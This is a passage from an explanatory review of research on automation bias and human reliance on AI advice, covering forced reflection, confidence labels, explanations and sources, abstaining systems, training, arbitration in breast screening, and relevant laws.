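| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong but barely changed their overall accuracy. The figures imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. At these rates, forced reflection would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. Even with forced reflection, people did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

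A stricter version asks people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but that people find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Users may well switch off such a feature if they can. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), making advice more worthwhile to check can also reduce over-reliance.

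### Confidence and past accuracy

An overall accuracy figure helps people decide how much to rely on a system, but not which of its recommendations to reject. A confidence score can help them decide which to reject if it is higher when the machine is right. Suppose a doctor and a program are each right 80% of the time. The program labels half its answers "sure", of which 95% are right, and half "unsure", of which 65% are right. If the doctor is equally accurate on both kinds of case, she will be right 87.5% of the time if she follows the "sure" answers and uses her own judgement for the rest. If the labels are unrelated to accuracy, she will still be right only 80% of the time.

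Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, possibly because people respond to signs of doubt by rejecting advice in general. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 US online workers answered difficult logic questions, saw a language model's advice and answered again. The advice was wrong half the time. Some people saw it with uncertain words highlighted, some with a standing reminder to verify it, and some in a form that argued for an answer without stating it.

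| Form of advice | Switch rate | Hold rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 110% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 127% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 114% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 121% |

Highlighting words the model had been unlikely to produce helped people keep right answers, but they seem to have corrected fewer wrong ones, so the sum of the two barely rose. How unlikely a word was is only a rough guide to whether the model's answer was wrong. The plain reminder did best, but it did not significantly improve reliance when the same people estimated quantities, and people may stop noticing a reminder that never changes. None of the changes significantly improved accuracy on either task.

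A system can adapt the information it shows to how much each person trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested a language model that gave reasons for its recommendation when a user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. Under-reliance among low-trust users fell from 65% to 44%, and over-reliance among high-trust users fell from 56% to 42%. Each figure covers only the error that group was prone to, and the supporting reasons might also have led low-trust users to accept more wrong advice.

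### Why explanations help in some studies and not others

Explanations should let people check a machine's reasoning, but they can also just make its answer more persuasive. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from a language model. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

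| Share who agreed with the model | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though people opened them only about a quarter of the time. All the sources were real and most were accurate, which isn't always true of sources from language models. When explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, agreement was 70%, compared with 83% when they were consistent, so people noticed some obvious flaws.

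The best choice again depends on the model's accuracy. By these figures, adding an explanation to the sources leads to more right answers if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. Below that, sources alone work better, because the explanation also makes the model's wrong answers more persuasive.

Explanations can make people follow a machine more often even if they learn nothing from them, which helps to explain why studies disagree. If the machine is more accurate than its users, following it more often will improve their decisions. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Their 2024 analysis found no significant effect on how people and machines together compared with the better of the two alone. That is a harder test because people who always agree with the machine can only match it.

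Explanations also differ in whether they give people something to check. Links to sources and visible contradictions do, but a fluent paragraph may not. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance when people predicted incomes or reoffending. A layperson who reads that a defendant's age matters cannot easily tell whether it matters in that defendant's case.

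People may also need to find out who was right before they can use explanations well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that participants were given the correct answers as they went along in only ten. With explanations but no correct answers, people using AI scored 0.31 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and correct answers, they scored 0.30 above that benchmark, though the margin of error included zero. None of the studies experimentally varied whether participants received the correct answers, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

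### Systems that sometimes give no advice

A system that is unsure can decline to advise. In the October 2026 personal finance experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people made eight decisions. The AI advised one group on all eight but gave the other group no advice on two of the middle decisions. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's answer on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

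Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, acceptance of the AI's advice was 53% in the group whose AI sometimes abstained and 38% in the group whose AI always gave advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results fit the researchers' view that confident people tire of weighing constant advice.

The researchers chose at random when the AI would abstain, regardless of how unsure it was, but they told participants that it advised when its input was likely to be beneficial. That message alone might have made its advice seem more valuable. All the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether the confident group would also have accepted more wrong advice. In real use, abstaining could also introduce a new error if a radiologist takes "no advice" to mean "nothing suspicious".

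### Training and feedback

Telling people about automation bias seems to reduce only some of their errors. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning about it, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. The West Point cadets followed less wrong advice than the public, but no one has isolated the effect of their training.

Practice with correct answers looks more promising, because it shows people how accurate both they and the machine are. In the experiment with language models that were consistently right or consistently wrong, students learned which models to trust only when they saw the correct answers. Berger and colleagues also found, by looking at individual decisions in three studies, that people learned to side with a more accurate AI if they had informative signals.

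Feedback can lead people to rely too much on a machine if the practice cases are too easy. In face-matching research that Kokje and colleagues describe, people who repeatedly saw that the AI was right relied on it more. Trainees therefore need to see the machine's typical failures as well as its successes, and to practise on cases where its recommendation conflicts with their colleagues' judgement.

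### Keeping a record of disagreements

An organisation can also plan for disagreements between a machine and human consensus, starting with a record of which turned out to be right each time. Overall accuracy figures don't show this, because they include cases where the two agreed.

A useful record of how often the machine is right takes time to build. If a machine was right in 14 of 20 disagreements, its true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. With 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. Whoever keeps the record also has to check what happened when people overruled the machine, or they will be assuming that the people were right.

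In a British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with an AI for the past scans of 45,602 women. Pairs of readers, called arbiters, settled disagreements, and at one of the two centres they also reviewed cases that both readers wanted to recall. The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer in the 39 months after their scans.

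The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women it had rightly flagged. Normal screening had caught only 13 of these cancers at the time; another 28 were found between screenings and 52 at the next one. These misses don't show that the arbiters were too sceptical, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check. Arbitration as a whole avoided about 3,900 needless recalls but missed about 117 cancers that at least one reader had flagged, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a delayed diagnosis is than an unnecessary recall.

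### Deciding in advance which source prevails

An organisation with a good record of past disagreements can set different rules for different kinds of case. Suppose a program is right in 80 of 100 disagreements with radiologists about calcium deposits, but in only 35 of 100 about distorted tissue. Always following the program gives 115 right answers out of 200, and always following the radiologists gives 85. Following the program on deposits and the radiologists on distortions gives 145.

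A rule like this also protects people from blame for siding with the more accurate source. But it needs exceptions for information the program doesn't have, such as recent surgery, and someone has to revise the rule when the software changes. The evidence for it here comes from arithmetic and from accidents such as Überlingen, which is weaker than evidence from a trial comparing teams with and without such a rule.

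### Sending the conflict to someone else

Another option is to give the case to a person who has seen neither opinion. Suppose a doctor, a machine and an arbiter are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The doctor and the machine disagree in 32 of 100 cases, and the arbiter gets about 26 of these right. Adding the 64 cases where the doctor and the machine are both right brings accuracy to about 90%. If the arbiter instead saw both opinions and always backed the doctor, accuracy would stay at 80%.

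Existing screening studies don't test this arrangement properly. Warren's arbiters could see the AI's assessment. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the ordinary readers worked without the AI's opinion, but when only the AI recommended recalling a woman, the senior panel saw the areas the AI had marked. These marks can direct a panel to a subtle tumour that it might miss if they were hidden. An arbiter could record an independent judgement first and then use the marks to check for anything missed. Even then, an arbiter who receives only disputed cases knows that a reader or the AI found something suspicious, unless the hospital mixes in some undisputed cases.

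Arbitration can't correct mistakes that the first two readers share, as *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out in a study of eye photographs. In the example above, these shared mistakes are the other four cases in 100. Arbitration also takes skilled readers' time. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that using AI as the second reader would increase arbitration reads by 60% but cut total reading time by 32%.

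De-Arteaga and colleagues propose choosing the second adviser deliberately. Their method estimates which expert's past judgements would push the model's prediction furthest in the opposite direction. When six physicians were divided over a cervical image, the method found one who disagreed with the model 72% of the time.

The researchers have not tested whether this improves decisions. If a doctor picks a colleague because she is likely to disagree, her disagreement is weak evidence that the machine is wrong, though her reasons may still be valuable. But people in the second-opinion experiments treated disagreement as grounds to doubt the AI whether or not the AI was right, so regularly consulting likely dissenters could lead them to reject more good advice.

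### What laws and guidelines require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is non-binding, calls on states to train personnel to understand the limits of military AI and reduce the risk of automation bias.

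The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University makes more specific proposals for military decision-support systems. It recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context staff may use a system, that operators pass examinations before using one in lethal operations, and that units renew their certification regularly. CSET also wants a designated officer in each unit to document system flaws and user mistakes. These recommendations are based on analysis, not trials. A log of mistakes would also omit the conflicts that people resolved correctly, so it could not show which side is usually right.

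The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving users accurate expectations of a system's performance and countering mental shortcuts, such as fixing on the first suggestion. Its discussion of automation bias, like the Act and the Declaration, is about people who rely on machines too much. An organisation could meet such standards by making its staff more sceptical, even if they then rejected so much good advice that their decisions got worse.

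### When the machine is much more accurate

A more basic objection to all these remedies is that a human check adds little when the machine is far better than the person. Suppose a program is right 98% of the time and a doctor 80%, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 212 times, and the program will be right in 196 of those. A doctor who often overrules the program will almost certainly do harm, and one who never overrules it adds nothing to its accuracy. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found where AI outperformed people suggest that this problem occurs in practice.

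They recommend giving people and the machine the parts of a task each does best, instead of having people review the machine's every decision. Only three of their experiments tested this, and the results were inconclusive, but in the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better performance.

One reply to the objection is that someone must be responsible for a decision that could injure or kill, and a program can't be. This is a reason to keep a person in charge even if accuracy doesn't improve. But this reason holds only if the person has the time, information and authority to refuse. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target has little chance to prevent a mistake, even though they can be blamed for it.

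The other reply is that average accuracy reveals little about rare failures, such as a new scanner that makes every reading wrong. Suppose a program handles 100 cases a day for 1,000 days, and on one of those days a fault makes all its answers wrong. Someone who notices at once prevents about 100 errors. If the same person wrongly overrules one in 1,000 of the program's right answers, that adds about 100 errors and cancels the benefit. Human checking is more valuable if the rare failures are unusually dangerous, or if the person watches for signs of a fault, such as a sudden jump in the number of flags, instead of deciding every case again. But people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable, so a hospital that depends on human checking should test it, for instance by adding known errors to the program's output in a simulation.
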